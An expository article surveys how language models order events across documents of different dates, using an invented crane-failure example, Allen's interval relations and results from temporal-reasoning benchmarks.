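# How language models handle chronology across documents of different dates

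## What a set of dated documents asks of a reader

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to write replies to requests. People often give a model several documents from different times and ask what happened, in what order, why, or which rule applied on a certain day. Historians, lawyers and intelligence analysts have long done this work by hand. It takes care because a single document usually involves several dates, and the date at the top is often not the one that matters for the question.

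Computer scientists study much of this under the name temporal question answering, which covers questions whose answers depend on time. *It's High Time* (Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025), a survey of that research, distinguishes two kinds of collection. A synchronic collection, such as a copy of Wikipedia from a given day, describes the world as of one moment. A diachronic collection, such as a newspaper archive, consists of dated documents from a long period. Two articles in a newspaper archive can contradict each other even though each is right about its own time, so a reader who finds a contradiction there has to work out whether somebody made a mistake or the world changed.

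### Four documents about a crane

Suppose that a model receives four documents about the same crane, all from 2025, in the order of this table. The example is invented.

| Place in the input | Document | Document date | Content | Event date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accident report | 20 June | The crane failed | 3 June |
| 2 | Order | 5 May | The weight limit falls from 40 to 30 tonnes | 1 July |
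| 3 | Letter | 10 June | Someone saw a crack | 28 May |
| 4 | Manual | 2 January | The weight limit is 40 tonnes | 2 January |

Presentation order is the order in which documents appear in the model's input, here failure, lower limit, crack, original limit. The document date is the day someone wrote or published a document, and sorting by it gives original limit, lower limit, crack, failure. The event date is the day something in a document took place, and sorting by it gives original limit, crack, failure, lower limit. Only this last order follows the crane's history. Sorting by document date puts the lower limit before the failure, which wrongly suggests that the crane was already working under that limit on 3 June.

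One document can contain dates for several events, so a reader has to work out which event a question is about before choosing a date. Managers issued the order on 5 May, and the change took effect on 1 July. If the question is when the managers decided on a lower limit, the right date is 5 May.

A single document also has a narration order, the order in which the text mentions events. An accident report might open with the collapse and then go back to the morning's checks. Literary scholars, following the theorist Gérard Genette, call any departure from chronology an anachrony, a flashback an analepsis and a flash-forward a prolepsis (*Time*, *Living Handbook of Narratology*). *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a job application that "had actually been shortlisted in July". The passage mentions this late, well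 after an interview, and the reader has to work out that the shortlisting came first. The models in the study also receive a separate list of the events, whose order need not match either the narration or the true chronology.

### Dates of documents, copies and questions

Documents often describe events that happened on a different date from their own. Piryani and colleagues mention a 2013 article about the 2010 Academy Awards, and they call the period that a text is about its focus time. A reader still needs the document date to interpret phrases such as "today" or "next week" in such an article. *TimeML*, a scheme by Pustejovsky, Castaño and colleagues for marking up times and events in text, represents these phrases as calculations. "Last week" is the week before the one that contains the document date, and "the week before last" is one week earlier.

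Counting from the wrong date can change the apparent order of events. If the letter about the crane placed the crack on "Wednesday of the week before last", counting back from the letter's own date, 10 June, would give Wednesday 28 May. A reader who mistakenly counted back from the date of the accident report, 20 June, would get Wednesday 4 June, the day after the failure, and would see the crack as a possible consequence of the failure rather than a possible cause.

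A copy of a document also has a collection date, the day someone fetched or archived it. Fetching an old version later does not update its text, as Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*. They describe a program that stores the current version of a page one day and fetches an out-of-date mirror the next, so the later copy holds the older text. If someone downloads the crane manual in August, the file still contains the rules of 2 January.

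The question date is the day a question is about, which may differ from the day someone asks it. If a lawyer asks in December what the crane could lift on 3 June, the question date is 3 June. *TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) records four times separately: when a user asks, what time the question mentions, when a document entered the collection, and what times its clauses concern.

Some questions don't state the dates they concern. A reader asked "What are the encryption rules for banks?" can only infer from the circumstances which period the asker has in mind. Piryani and colleagues discuss a question about President Obama's climate policy in his "late years of service". The reader must first work out which years that phrase covers, then look for documents from those years instead of later retrospectives.

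### Which limit applied on 3 June

A rule, recommendation or fact holds for a span of time, called its validity period. The version in force is the version of a text that applies on the question date. The manual's limit of 40 tonnes holds from 2 January through 30 June. On 1 July the order supersedes that limit (replaces it from a stated date) and lowers it to 30 tonnes. The limit on 3 June was therefore 40 tonnes, although a newer document gives 30.

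Trusting the newest document often works where each edition stands alone, as with yearly rankings. Nam and colleagues explain why it fails for laws, regulations and company policies. An amendment changes a few clauses and leaves the rest as they were. It can be issued on one date and take effect on another, as with the crane. An old clause can also still apply to some people. In one of their examples, students who enrolled before 2021 keep the old graduation rules. Each clause therefore has its own period of validity, so a single date for the whole document can be too coarse.

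They measure how well a clause fits a question by distance in time. The distance is zero if the question date falls inside the clause's validity period, and otherwise it is the gap between the question date and the nearer end of that period. For a question about 3 June, the manual's limit has a distance of 0 days and the order's limit a distance of 28 days. By document date, however, the order is closer, since it came out 29 days before the failure and the manual came out five months before.

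The answer of 40 tonnes rests on the assumption that the limit stayed in place until something ended it, because nobody writing the manual in January could know what would apply in June. Allen (1983), in *Maintaining Knowledge about Temporal Intervals*, calls this persistence. In his example, a car parked in a lot this morning should still be there now, though it could have been stolen or towed. If an emergency order of 30 May had changed the limit for 3 June but was missing from the pile, a reader of the four documents could not tell.

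### Before, during and meets

"Before" and "after" are usually enough to order single events, such as the sighting of the crack and the later failure. But limits last for months, and when two things last, one can end as the other begins, they can overlap, or one can contain the other. Allen, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, took stretches of time, which he called intervals, as his basic unit and listed every way two intervals can be related in time.

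There are 13 such relations, which can be counted from the end points. The start of one interval can fall before another interval, at its start, inside it, at its end, or after it. The end of the first interval can fall in any of the same five places. In 15 of the 25 combinations, the end does not fall in an earlier place than the start. Two of those 15 are ruled out because the interval would start and end at the same instant.

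The crane needs three of the 13. Write X⁻ for the start of an interval X and X⁺ for its end.

- X is *before* Y if X⁺ < Y⁻. The sighting of the crack is before the failure.
- X *meets* Y if X⁺ = Y⁻. The 40-tonne period meets the 30-tonne period.
- X is *during* Y if X⁻ > Y⁻ and X⁺ < Y⁺. The failure is during the 40-tonne period.

"After" is the reverse of "before". "Meets" requires care at the boundary, since 1 July must fall under exactly one of the two limits. One convention counts the first instant of a period as inside it and the last as outside. Allen thought this artificial, which was one of his reasons for starting from intervals rather than instants. The convention is still useful in practice, and *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) uses it for the facts that an AI system stores about its conversations.

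The relations become useful in combination. According to Allen, whatever holds throughout a period also holds at any time within it. The 40-tonne limit held throughout its period and the failure fell during that period, so the limit was 40 tonnes when the failure occurred. The failure was also before the 30-tonne period, because it was during the 40-tonne period, which meets the 30-tonne period. Neither inference requires dates, and Allen designed the method for the many statements about time that come without them, such as "We found the letter while John was away."

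### Why the crane failed, and who knew what

The lower limit that managers set took effect four weeks after the crane failed, so the crew could not have caused the failure by ignoring it. A reader who overlooks the dates could easily conclude that they did. That conclusion would be an anachronism, which places a fact, idea or cause in a time to which it does not belong.

The order already existed on 3 June, so the crew may well have known that a lower limit was coming, and perhaps the managers were worried in May. Both points concern whether anyone had a warning, not whether anyone broke a rule, and the four documents do not settle them. The documents also do not give the weight of the load, so a reader cannot tell whether the crane was carrying 25 tonnes that day or 45.

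The crack is a better candidate because it came first, but that is still weak evidence. Pustejovsky and colleagues note that an event must do more than precede another to cause it, and the crack may have been in a part that had nothing to do with the failure. The order of events can rule out a cause, but to conclude that the crack caused the failure, a reader also needs some account of how it did so.

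Whether the operator was right to run the crane on 3 June depends on what the operator knew at the time. Someone saw the crack on 28 May, but the letter dates from 10 June, a week after the failure, so it may not show what the operator knew on 3 June. Database researchers have names for the two times involved. *The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Dyreson and colleagues, 1998) defines the valid time of a fact as the time when it is true, and its transaction time as the time when a database holds it as current. Valid time can lie in the future, but transaction time cannot.

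A fact may be true before anyone records it, or recorded before it is true, as *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) explains for AI systems that keep a memory. The crane documents contain one case of each. The crack was there on 28 May but wasn't entered in the file until 10 June. The 30-tonne limit was entered on 5 May and took effect on 1 July.

If both times are kept, a reader can ask, as in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), what a system believed on Tuesday about how things stood on Friday. The reader can also tell a fact that lapsed, like the 40-tonne limit, from a claim that was false all along, such as a misprint in the manual.

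Nam and colleagues build a related rule into their system, under which a document can support an answer only if it was available by the time of the question. For the operator's decision, the cut-off is 3 June, which allows the manual and the order but excludes the letter and the accident report, unless other evidence shows that news of the crack reached the operator earlier. No such cut-off applies to the question of why the crane failed, and the accident report may be the best evidence for answering it.

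### What the model has to work with

A model's context is everything that a person or program supplies in its input. In the crane example, the context is the four documents and the question. Trained-in knowledge is information the model acquired in training. Researchers call it parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They can test for it with closed-book questions, which the model answers without any documents. A model has no trained-in knowledge of an invented crane, but its trained-in knowledge of a famous accident may include how the investigation ended, regardless of the dates of the documents in its context.

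Retrieval is a search step that selects documents from a larger collection and places them in the context before the model answers. Many search systems compare words or meanings, so they would rate the manual and the order as very similar because both concern the weight limit of the same crane. If the search returned only an amendment with the new figure, the context would contain nothing about the old one.

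Reasoning effort is how much intermediate reasoning a model may do before it answers. Some models have a setting for it, and Oh and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 at both high and low effort. At higher effort, a model has more room to write out the dates and compare them, but extra reasoning cannot supply a date that the documents lack.

### Five steps at which a model can fail

Researchers have long divided the task of understanding time in text into parts. *TempEval-3* (UzZaman, Llorens and colleagues, 2012) set three tasks for a 2013 competition: find the time expressions, find the events, and relate them to one another and to the document date. The third task depended on the first two. Reading a set of documents from different dates involves more tasks, because rules and knowledge change along with events. A model has to find the dates, order the events, choose the text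 that applied on the date the question is about, explain causes, and leave out later knowledge when the question requires it.

An error in one item on this list carries into later ones, so a wrong date for the crack leads to a wrong order of events and then a wrong explanation. A model can also get every date right and still apply the 30-tonne limit to 3 June. The wrong answer alone would not show whether the model missed the words "from 1 July", gave priority to the newest document, or treated the question as being about the present day, and each fault needs a different remedy.

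## Rebuilding a timeline from several texts

Researchers have two main ways of testing whether a model can rebuild a chronology. The easier test gives the model a shuffled list of events to put in order, so it doesn't have to decide what counts as an event or whether two documents describe the same one. The harder test gives it only the documents and a topic, so it has to find the events, date them, merge duplicate reports and sort what is left. A model can sort a list perfectly and still build a poor timeline from documents, so interpreting a score requires knowing which test produced it.

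### Scoring an order of five events

The crane's history has five events if the managers' decision counts separately from the change it brought about:

1. The 40-tonne limit takes effect (2 January).
2. Managers issue the order (5 May).
3. Someone sees a crack (28 May).
4. The crane fails (3 June).
5. The 30-tonne limit takes effect (1 July).

Exact match gives an answer 1 if the whole order is right and 0 otherwise. Rank correlation gives partial credit. The version that most researchers use here is Kendall's τ (tau), which looks at every pair of events. If C pairs are in the right order and D pairs are in the wrong order, then

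τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

Five events make ten pairs. If a model swaps the crack and the failure but gets everything else right, nine pairs are right and one is wrong, so τ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. If it instead moves the new limit from the end to the front, that event is on the wrong side of all four others. Four pairs are then wrong and six are right, so τ is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2.

| Order returned | Pairs wrong | Kendall's τ | Exact match |
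|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 5, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10 | −1 | 0 |

Random orders have an average τ of 0. The share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2, so 90% of pairs are in the right order when τ is 0.8, and 60% are when τ is 0.2.

Kendall's τ weights all pairs equally, which is a weakness if some matter more than others. Swapping the order with the crack lowers τ by the same amount as swapping the crack with the failure, but only the second mistake rules out the crack as a possible cause of the failure. Some papers also report Spearman's ρ, which squares how far each event is out of place, so large displacements lower the score disproportionately. The two faulty answers described above score 0.9 and 0 on this measure.

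All of these scores assume that the events have a single correct order. If two events happened on the same day, the documents may not show which came first, and a strict scorer will still mark one of the two possible orders wrong.

### Sorting events from memory

Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, tested chronological sorting without documents. Their interest came from finance, where analysts who test a model's forecasts on old news want to tell it to ignore everything after a certain date. That instruction can work only if the model knows the order of events.

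They asked GPT-4.1 for the year of each event and kept only the events it dated correctly, so that a wrong order could not come from not knowing a date. This left 100 events, one for each year of the twentieth century, from which they drew 20 shuffled lists of each length. The last column below is calculated from the correlations.

| Events in list | Exact match | Kendall's τ | Pairs in list | Pairs wrong, on average |
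|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 10 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 45 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 190 | 12 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 1,225 | 116 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 4,950 | about 840 |

For lists of five to 20 events, the model gets about 6% of pairs wrong, so the correlation barely changes. But the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the list's length, and exact match requires every pair to be right. Swapping two neighbours lowers τ by 0.2 in a list of five and by only 0.01 in a list of 20, but in both cases the list fails exact match. GPT-4.1 got the general order of the century's events right but almost never produced a perfect list. That may be enough for an overview, but not for establishing whether a warning came before an accident.

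Spacing the events further apart helped only a little. With most events at least 50 years apart, exact match was 0.55 for five events, 0.20 for ten and zero for 15.

The researchers ran the same test on 43 US presidents, leaving out Grover Cleveland and Donald Trump because their terms were not consecutive. GPT-4.1's rank correlation dipped for medium-length lists and rose to 1.00 for the full list. Yet its exact match on the full list was zero, because in 95% of those trials it added a president who was not on the list. The extra names can only have been Cleveland or Trump. The model seems to have reproduced a memorized sequence instead of sorting the names it was given.

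Models ordered the presidents much more accurately when they reasoned more. GPT-5 at medium and high reasoning effort put them in perfect order at every list length. At low effort it made errors only on lists of 25 names, where its exact-match rate was 0.95, and at minimal effort it did about as badly as GPT-4.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ordered every list perfectly with extended thinking on, but did far worse on longer lists with it off. In one reasoning trace, Claude first wrote out the terms of office and then checked each name against the list. However, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman did not repeat this comparison on the twentieth-century events, and the order of the presidents appears many times in any model's training data.

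In a second task, the model had to select names before sorting them. Asked for the presidents born in Ohio or Virginia, GPT-4.1 did not pick the right 15 in any of 100 attempts. It included James Buchanan and Millard Fillmore every time, though neither was born in those states. Claude picked the right set twice in 100 attempts without extended thinking and 98 times with it, and GPT-5 at medium effort did so every time. Correctly ordering the wrong names is of little use, and the same problem arises with the documents discussed below, where the model has to choose which events belong on the timeline.

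Only GPT-4.1 was tested on the third task, spotting anachronisms. When asked whether a given president could have made a telephone call or used generative AI while in office, it was right more than 90% of the time, but it wrongly answered that Barack Obama and George W. Bush could have used generative AI. It had more trouble determining whether several presidents were ever alive at the same time, which is true if the latest birth comes no later than the earliest death. In batches of six questions, half with the answer yes, accuracy fell from 95% for two presidents to 85% for four, mostly because the model missed real overlaps.

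These results all concern clearly named events that the model remembered and had already shown it could date. The GPT-5 result therefore suggests that sorting is not the main obstacle for a model that has the dates and some room to reason. When a model works from documents, much of the task is establishing the dates. Relying on memory can also mislead it. In an example from *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), nine models without documents sorted three customs allowances by size, but eight of the nine found the true order once they had the texts.

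### From three news events to a whole timeline

*Analyzing Temporal Complex Events with Large Language Models?* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduced TCELongBench, an early large test with supplied documents. The team built it from 2,289 running news stories averaging 29 articles each. They had a model condense each day's coverage into short statements, then used these to make almost 89,000 questions about details, order and likely next developments. An ordering question consists of three statements that share a person, place or organisation and come from neighbouring dates. In one, Syria asks for a meeting of the UN Security Council over the Golan Heights, the United States prepares to redraw its maps, and a Lebanese official comments on the border. The right order follows the dates of the coverage, 28, 29 and 31 March 2019.

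That method treats the document date as the event date, which works only if each statement describes something that has just happened. Zhang and colleagues used a model to filter out older events and background facts. People then checked a sample and found that about 78% of the ordering questions met this condition. A model could therefore lose marks on some of the remaining questions for correctly working out an earlier event date.

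The benchmark *TIME*, by Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), reuses these news stories. It also includes passages about things like the jobs a person has held, written from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and long conversations between two people over many sessions. Its 38,522 questions fall into three levels. The lowest covers finding dates, calculating durations and saying which of two events came first. The middle covers facts identified by a time expression, such as someone's second job or their occupation between 1967 and 1973. The highest covers overlapping events, whole timelines, and what would follow if an event had happened at another time.

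The table gives two models' scores out of 100 on the hand-checked part of the benchmark. The timeline column counts only exact matches, while the other columns allow partial credit. The ranges for news come from three search methods.

| Material | Model | Dating an event | Ordering two events | Whole timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge passages | GPT-4o | 83 | 90 | 20 |
| Knowledge passages | o3-mini | 81 | 93 | 33 |
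| News | GPT-4o | 76–81 | 43–53 | 14–24 |
| News | o3-mini | 73–78 | 60–63 | 24–28 |
| Conversations | GPT-4o | 53 | 77 | 0 |
| Conversations | o3-mini | 45 | 87 | 10 |

The news timelines have only three events, so a random guess at their order is right one time in six, or 17%. The best score of 28 is not far above that. Retrieval probably explains part of the low score. The articles on a single story came to more than 500,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so the models were given only the three articles that a search program picked out. If none of those articles covered an event, the model had no information for placing it. Each task also has only about 30 questions, so a gap of a few points between two search methods may be due to a single question.

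Models often failed to find the dates in the conversations, where speakers tend to say things like "last Saturday" instead of giving a date. Extra reasoning did not reliably help. Wei and colleagues compared a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained to reason at length. In the conversations, the reasoning version scored 24 points higher on ordering two events but 12 points lower on dating an event. They think a model that starts from a wrong date can reason at length without correcting it.

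### Ten news articles with the dates removed

In *Sequencing News Articles with Large Language Models within Enterprise Risk Management Context*, Debeljak, Mladenić and Kenda removed the dates at the top of articles so that models could not sort by them. In 2025 they gave 20 models three shuffled sets of ten business articles from March to early May of that year. One set covered US tariffs and the European Union, one the price of gold, and one the war in Ukraine.

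The average τ was 0.78 for the tariff set, 0.63 for the gold set and 0.02 for the war set, the last being about what random shuffling would give. Even the best model scored only 0.38 on the war articles. Averaged over the three sets, Grok 4 scored 0.75 and GPT-5 scored 0.73.

The researchers then told the models which article came first and which came last. The average on the war articles rose by 0.65, to 0.67. Some of that gain follows directly from the hints, because the first and last articles are in 17 of the 45 pairs. A model that placed those two as told and shuffled the other eight would average about 0.38. The rest must come from the models ordering the middle articles better once they knew the first and last. With both hints, Grok 4 averaged 0.99 over the three sets.

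It is hard to say how much of the failure on the war articles was due to the models rather than the task. The answer key is the order of publication, but two articles about the same week of fighting could have been published in either order, and the text may not show which came first. Debeljak and colleagues noticed that some of the models' explanations would have supported a different, equally plausible order. They did not test people on the same articles, so there is no human score for comparison.

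### "Three years later" instead of a year

Many texts give some dates and leave the reader to calculate others. In *Time Tells*, Sun, Tong and colleagues replaced some of the years in short biographical passages with phrases such as "eight years later". They then asked models and three human readers to sort the events.

With full dates, all three readers got 56% of the passages exactly right. GPT-4 got 60%, and two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and QwQ-32B, got 63%. With mixed expressions, the readers' scores fell to between 30% and 42% and GPT-4's fell to 42%, while the reasoning models stayed at about 60%. The reasoning models seem to have an advantage, but the comparison is rough because the 30 passages with full dates were different from the 70 with mixed expressions.

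*Temporal Reasoning Breaks under Mixed Time Expressions in Large Language Models*, a March 2026 follow-up by Sun, Tong and colleagues, fixed this by using the same biographies in both forms. This time the reasoning models also did worse on the rewritten passages. QwQ-32B got the order wrong in 21% of four-event passages with full dates and in 41% after the rewriting. With ten events, the error rates were 68% and 92%. The rewriting raised QwQ's error rate by 19 points where the original dates were precise and by 26 where they were coarse.

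Some of these errors may not be the model's. In the researchers' example, the year 1953 becomes "about seven years after the founding of the People's Republic of China", which would be 1956. The events in that passage are still in the right order, but they would not be if another event had happened in 1954. An expression like "the early 1980s" can also leave the order unclear if the next event dates from 1982.

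*Time Tells* also reports that exact match fell to 3% or less for all three models tested when the researchers hid one year in a set of four sentences. They conclude that models depend heavily on explicit dates. That may be true, but the missing year alone can't explain so large a drop. A reader who sorted the three dated sentences and guessed where to put the fourth would be exactly right a quarter of the time and would average a τ of at least 0.5. The models' τ was about 0, so they must also have misplaced sentences whose years were not hidden. The prompt may have contributed. The sentences in its worked example were already in order, and two of the four sentences in the sample question have the same year, 1961.

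### Long conversation histories

Much of the 2026 work on chronological order in long inputs uses conversations between a person and an AI assistant. The common test is BEAM, from *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025). It has 100 computer-written conversations of 100,000 to 10 million tokens and 2,000 questions, a tenth of which ask for the order in which something developed. The four models tested, including GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored between 0.16 and 0.27 on these ordering questions at every length, with or without a search step.

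Those low scores are surprising because the conversations run forward in time, so a model could get most orders right by reading from top to bottom. That would not work with shuffled documents. But BEAM's ordering score also drops when an answer leaves out events, so a score of 0.2 does not mean that 60% of the pairs were right. A model that recalls only two of six events will score poorly even if it puts them in the right order.

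Later papers use the same questions with different scoring, which makes progress hard to measure:

- *SelfMem* (2026) reports (τ + 1)/2 instead of τ. On that scale a random order of the right events gets 0.5 instead of 0.
- *Wontopos Tablet 2* (2026) describes a first attempt that gave credit for each expected item in an answer instead of using rank correlation. This raised the overall BEAM score by about four points. Ordering is one of ten equally common question types, so the ordering score itself must have risen by around 40.
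- *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026) changes how the scorer pairs up events. The original program compares each line of an answer with each expected event separately and accepts the first match. The new version looks at both lists together and allows each event only one partner.

*MemStrata* (October 2026) reported 0.562 on 30 ordering questions about conversations of up to a million tokens, using Qwen 3.8 27B, a model small enough to run locally. That score is well above the 2025 figures, but it averages credit given item by item, the kind of scoring that had inflated the *Wontopos* result, and the researchers did not calculate τ. The result shows that a small current model can recall a good part of what happened in a very long history, but it remains unclear whether the model also puts the events in the right order.

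### Finding, dating and joining reports

The most detailed recent results for ordinary documents come from *TimelineAgent* (Min, Bao and colleagues, October 2026), which gave models a collection of news articles and a topic and asked for a complete timeline. The topic could be a person or company, one aspect of a disaster, such as the human impact of an earthquake, or a political promise whose consequences the model had to trace. A typical timeline drew on six to nine articles.

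They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of the model's timeline that is correct with the share of the true timeline that the model found. DeepSeek-V3 with an ordinary prompt scored 17.5 out of 100 for people and companies, 28.2 for disasters and 12.5 for promises. Their own system, which splits the job into stages, raised these scores to 37.9, 42.9 and 33.1. DeepSeek-V3 is well behind the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better. To find where the errors arise, the researchers replaced the output of one stage at a time with the right answer and measured how much the final timeline improved.

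| Given to the system | People and companies | Disasters | Political promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.9 | 42.9 | 33.1 |
| The right events | 67.6 | 69.8 | 71.4 |
| The right dates | 55.6 | 52.4 | 41.0 |
| The right grouping of reports | 42.1 | 56.1 | 39.4 |

Choosing the events was the biggest problem everywhere, and it was worst for promises, where few of the events in the articles were relevant. Choosing them also requires judging what actually happened. In timelines about people and companies, the system keeps events that a text announces with "will" and drops those that depend on an "if". By that rule, the crane's new limit belongs on the timeline as soon as the order announces it, but "if the crack widens, we will close the site" does not.

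Dating events mattered most for people and companies, whose stories can stretch over years. A system has to work out when an event happened from clues in the text, such as a date, a verb tense or a phrase like "two days earlier". These clues may not give a full date. Min and colleagues replace any missing part with Xs, so an event from an unknown day in June 2025 becomes 2025-06-XX, and a reader can't tell whether it came before or after 3 June. *CliniCIRCA* (2026), which builds patient histories from hospital discharge summaries, likewise marks a date as exact only if the summary states it. It labels inferred dates as approximate and gives no more detail than the text supports, sometimes only a year.

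For disasters, joining reports of the same event mattered more than dating events. Many articles cover the same few days and describe the same deaths and rescues in different words. If a system fails to join two reports of one collapse, the timeline shows two collapses. If it joins reports too readily, it can merge an aftershock with the main earthquake. Dates help because two reports with different event dates probably describe different events, but a dating error can then split one event in two.

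Events with complete dates can be sorted by date, so the table has no row for sorting. Keeping one consistent order becomes a separate problem when some dates are missing and the model has to rely on statements such as "after the inspection". It may judge that the inspection came before the repair, the repair before the letter, and the letter before the inspection. Each judgement can look reasonable alone, but no timeline can contain all three. Sakhawat and colleagues examine this kind of consistency using Allen's relations. *TimelineReasoner* (2026) describes a system that drafts a whole news timeline, then looks for gaps and contradictions and returns to the articles to fill in what is missing.

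## When the order on the page is taken for the order of events

When a text gives no dates, a reader can guess that events happened in the order the text presents them. This guess is usually right, so a model that relies on it can do well on most stories. But it will get the order wrong with flashbacks, reports that open with the latest news, and collections of documents in no particular order, and it may then mistake a later event for the cause of an earlier one.

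### How often the first-mentioned event came first

Sakhawat and colleagues wrote 360 short narratives for their study of Allen's interval relations. When one event in a pair clearly came before the other, the text mentions it first 76% of the time. The two orders match less often in MATRES, a collection of mostly news texts in which people have marked the order of events. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first-mentioned event happened first in 50% of MATRES pairs and second in 32%, and that the rest are simultaneous or unclear. Among the pairs with a clear order, the first-mentioned event therefore happened first about 61% of the time.

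Lists can mislead in the same way. In *Test of Time*, Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues (2024) gave Gemini Advanced a list of Chelsea's head coaches with their dates, newest first, and asked who came before Pochettino. The answer is Lampard, who returned for a second spell from April to June 2023, but the list gives the dates of both his spells on one line further down. Gemini answered correctly with the real names, but chose Potter, the coach on the very next line, when the researchers replaced the names with codes. They think its correct answer had relied on memorized facts about football. A reader who went down the list without comparing dates would also choose Potter, but so would one who followed the codes, which ran from E5 down to E1.

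When events are listed in order, a model can rely on that order instead of the dates, so a test may not show whether it uses the dates. In *Put the World Back*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave models the plays of a basketball game in order, with one missing, and asked which of four plays filled the gap. Removing all the times from the input lowered the scores of the three stronger models by only three to five percentage points. When the researchers instead attached times to the wrong plays, GLM-5.3-Flash detected the mismatch in only 1% of runs.

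In their second task, the models saw six to eight news summaries and a separate, jumbled list of event times, and had to choose the correct order of events from four options. Without the times, GLM-5.3-Flash's accuracy fell from 52% to 12%. Guessing would give 25%, but many of its runs ended without a choice. Claude Sonnet 5 still scored 43% without the times, probably because it had learned about the events in training.

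### How a model keeps track of position

To use order of mention as a cue, a model needs some record of where each passage appeared in its input. In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) looked for that record in the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. They gave the models the full text of Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, then showed them two 50-word extracts and asked which had come first in the text. They asked the same question of 97 people who had finished the book within the past 30 days.

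People and models both did little better than chance when the extracts were close together, and both improved as the distance grew. The models reached 70% accuracy or more for extracts far apart.

The models might have inferred the order from the plot, since a murder comes before its solution. To test this, the researchers cut the novel into blocks of four sentences and shuffled them. The correct order was now that of the shuffled text, so the plot was of little use. Accuracy did not change significantly for either model.

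They then examined the models' attention heads, components that let a model draw on earlier parts of its input while it processes the current part. In each model, one head stood out because, when the model reread an extract, part of the head's output rose or fell according to where the extract had appeared in the original text. The researchers had identified this signal using a list of 60,000 random nouns, which has no story, and it also worked on a parliamentary transcript. Removing the signal cut accuracy by 10–15%, to near chance, and strengthening it in the smaller model raised accuracy by up to 9%.

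The signal tracks where an event appears in the input, not when it happened. For the four crane documents, it would put the failure first because the accident report came first in the input. But Pink and colleagues asked only about order in the text, where relying on the signal is correct. Their experiments show that the information is available to a model, but not that models rely on it when asked about the dates or order of events.

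### GPT-3.5 and the order of mention

The most extreme case of a model following the order of mention comes from an old model. Fang and colleagues use the term narrative bias for the tendency to assume that events happened in the order a text mentions them. In one of their examples, a news story first describes how events are now helping the politician Charles Schumer and then mentions a topic that came up in Saturday's debate. A reader with this bias would wrongly conclude that the debate came after the events helping Schumer.

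GPT-3.5 scored 85.8 out of 100 on pairs of events from MATRES where the order of mention matched the order of events, and 2.57 on pairs where it did not. Two other wordings of the prompt gave similar results. A program that always answered that the first-mentioned event came first would produce a similar pattern.

Fang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 had this bias because it processes text from left to right. That can't be the whole explanation, because the version of ChatGPT they tested does the same and scored 37.6 on the mismatched pairs, against 39.8 overall. ChatGPT was weak at this task but not especially biased. The researchers also gave each model invented paragraphs in which the two events had a different relation from the one it had first chosen. This raised GPT-3.5's score on the mismatched pairs to 16.6 and left ChatGPT's about the same.

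### 360 narratives and a grid of relations

Sakhawat and colleagues tested much newer models on a harder task in October 2026. Their 360 narrative passages contain 7,627 events, with a median of 17 per passage. Only 22 passages mention a year or a day of the month, so the reader has to rely on verb tenses and phrases such as "twelve days later".

For each passage, a model received the text and a list of its events, and had to fill every cell of a grid with one of Allen's 13 relations. Each cell gives the relation of the row to the column. A correct grid for three items from the crane's history would look like this.

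| | Failure | Sighting of crack | 40-tonne period |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Failure** | – | after | during |
| **Sighting of crack** | before | – | during |
| **40-tonne period** | contains | contains | – |

Each pair appears twice, once in each direction. The researchers scored the upper right half and used the lower left half to check whether a model's two answers for each pair were consistent. The longest list, with 78 events, has 3,003 pairs, and the whole collection has 101,880.

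The right answer is "before" in 60.7% of these pairs, so a program that always answers "before" is right that often without reading anything. For this reason the researchers made macro-F1 their main measure. It averages the F1 scores for the 13 relations, so a rare relation counts as much as a common one. The always-before program finds every true "before", and 60.7% of its answers are correct, so its F1 for that relation is 2 × 0.607 / 1.607 = 0.755. It scores 0 on the other twelve, so its macro-F1 is 0.755 / 13 = 0.058.

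| System | Macro-F1 | Accuracy, all pairs | Share of pairs answered | Accuracy, answered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.270 | 0.452 | 0.600 | 0.753 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.215 | 0.350 | 0.481 | 0.728 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.128 | 0.328 | 0.577 | 0.569 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 0.119 | 0.202 | 0.345 | 0.585 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.049 |
| Always "before" | 0.058 | 0.607 | 1.000 | 0.607 |

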